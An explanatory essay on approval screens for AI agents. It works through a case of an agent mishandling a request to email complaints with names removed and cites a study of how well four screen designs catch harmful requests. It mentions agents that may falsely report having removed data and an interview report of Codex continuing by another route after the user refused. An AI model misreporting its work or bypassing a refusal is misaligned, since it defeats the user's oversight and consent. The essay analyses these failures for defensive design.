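Suppose an employee tells her agent, "Send Priya last month's complaints, without the customers' names." The agent copies 40 complaints from the customer records into a file but leaves the names in. It also finds two colleagues called Priya and picks the one in sales. A bad confirmation might look like this:

> The assistant wants to use **email.send** with the attachment **complaints.csv**.
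>
> Allow once · Always allow · Deny

Nothing here is false, but the screen would look exactly the same if the agent had done everything right. "Always allow" would also turn a question about one email into a lasting permission to send others. A better version would be:

> You asked: "Send Priya last month's complaints, without the customers' names."
>
> The assistant is about to email **complaints.csv** to **Priya Shah (Sales)**. The file contains 40 complaints **and the customers' names**. View file
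>
> You didn't say which Priya. You also have a colleague called Priya Rao (Legal).
>
> You can't take this email back after sending it.
>
> Remove names and send to Priya Shah · Remove names and send to Priya Rao · Don't send

To answer, she has to choose between the two Priyas instead of pressing the usual "Allow" button, which may make her read the screen.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports much of this design. In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval screen, and each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

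| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

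The evidence that more information helps is stronger than the evidence that spelling out the effect helps. After adjustment, the last screen reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the plausible range was from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. They would probably approve a larger share in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all requests are harmful.

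The facts on a good confirmation screen also have to come from a source other than the agent. An agent that failed to remove the names, or that an attacker controls, may well report that it removed them. Hossain and colleagues use separate software that records which files the agent read and what it made from them. In a test, this software detected 89.2% of violations. When it misses one, the user may see a clear, reassuring screen with false information.

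"Don't send" is also ambiguous, because it could rule out only this email or any way of sharing the complaints. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued by another route. If the employee refuses because she doesn't want the complaints to leave her department, the agent shouldn't put the file on a shared drive instead. She needs a way to refuse all sharing outside her department, as well as this particular email.

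At 33 seconds each, a hundred such confirmations would take almost an hour. They make sense for an email that can't be taken back, especially if the agent had to guess the recipient, but not for every contact it looks up. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. This saves the user a click, but her silence isn't permission, so the agent is still relying on her request or on a guess about what she would accept.
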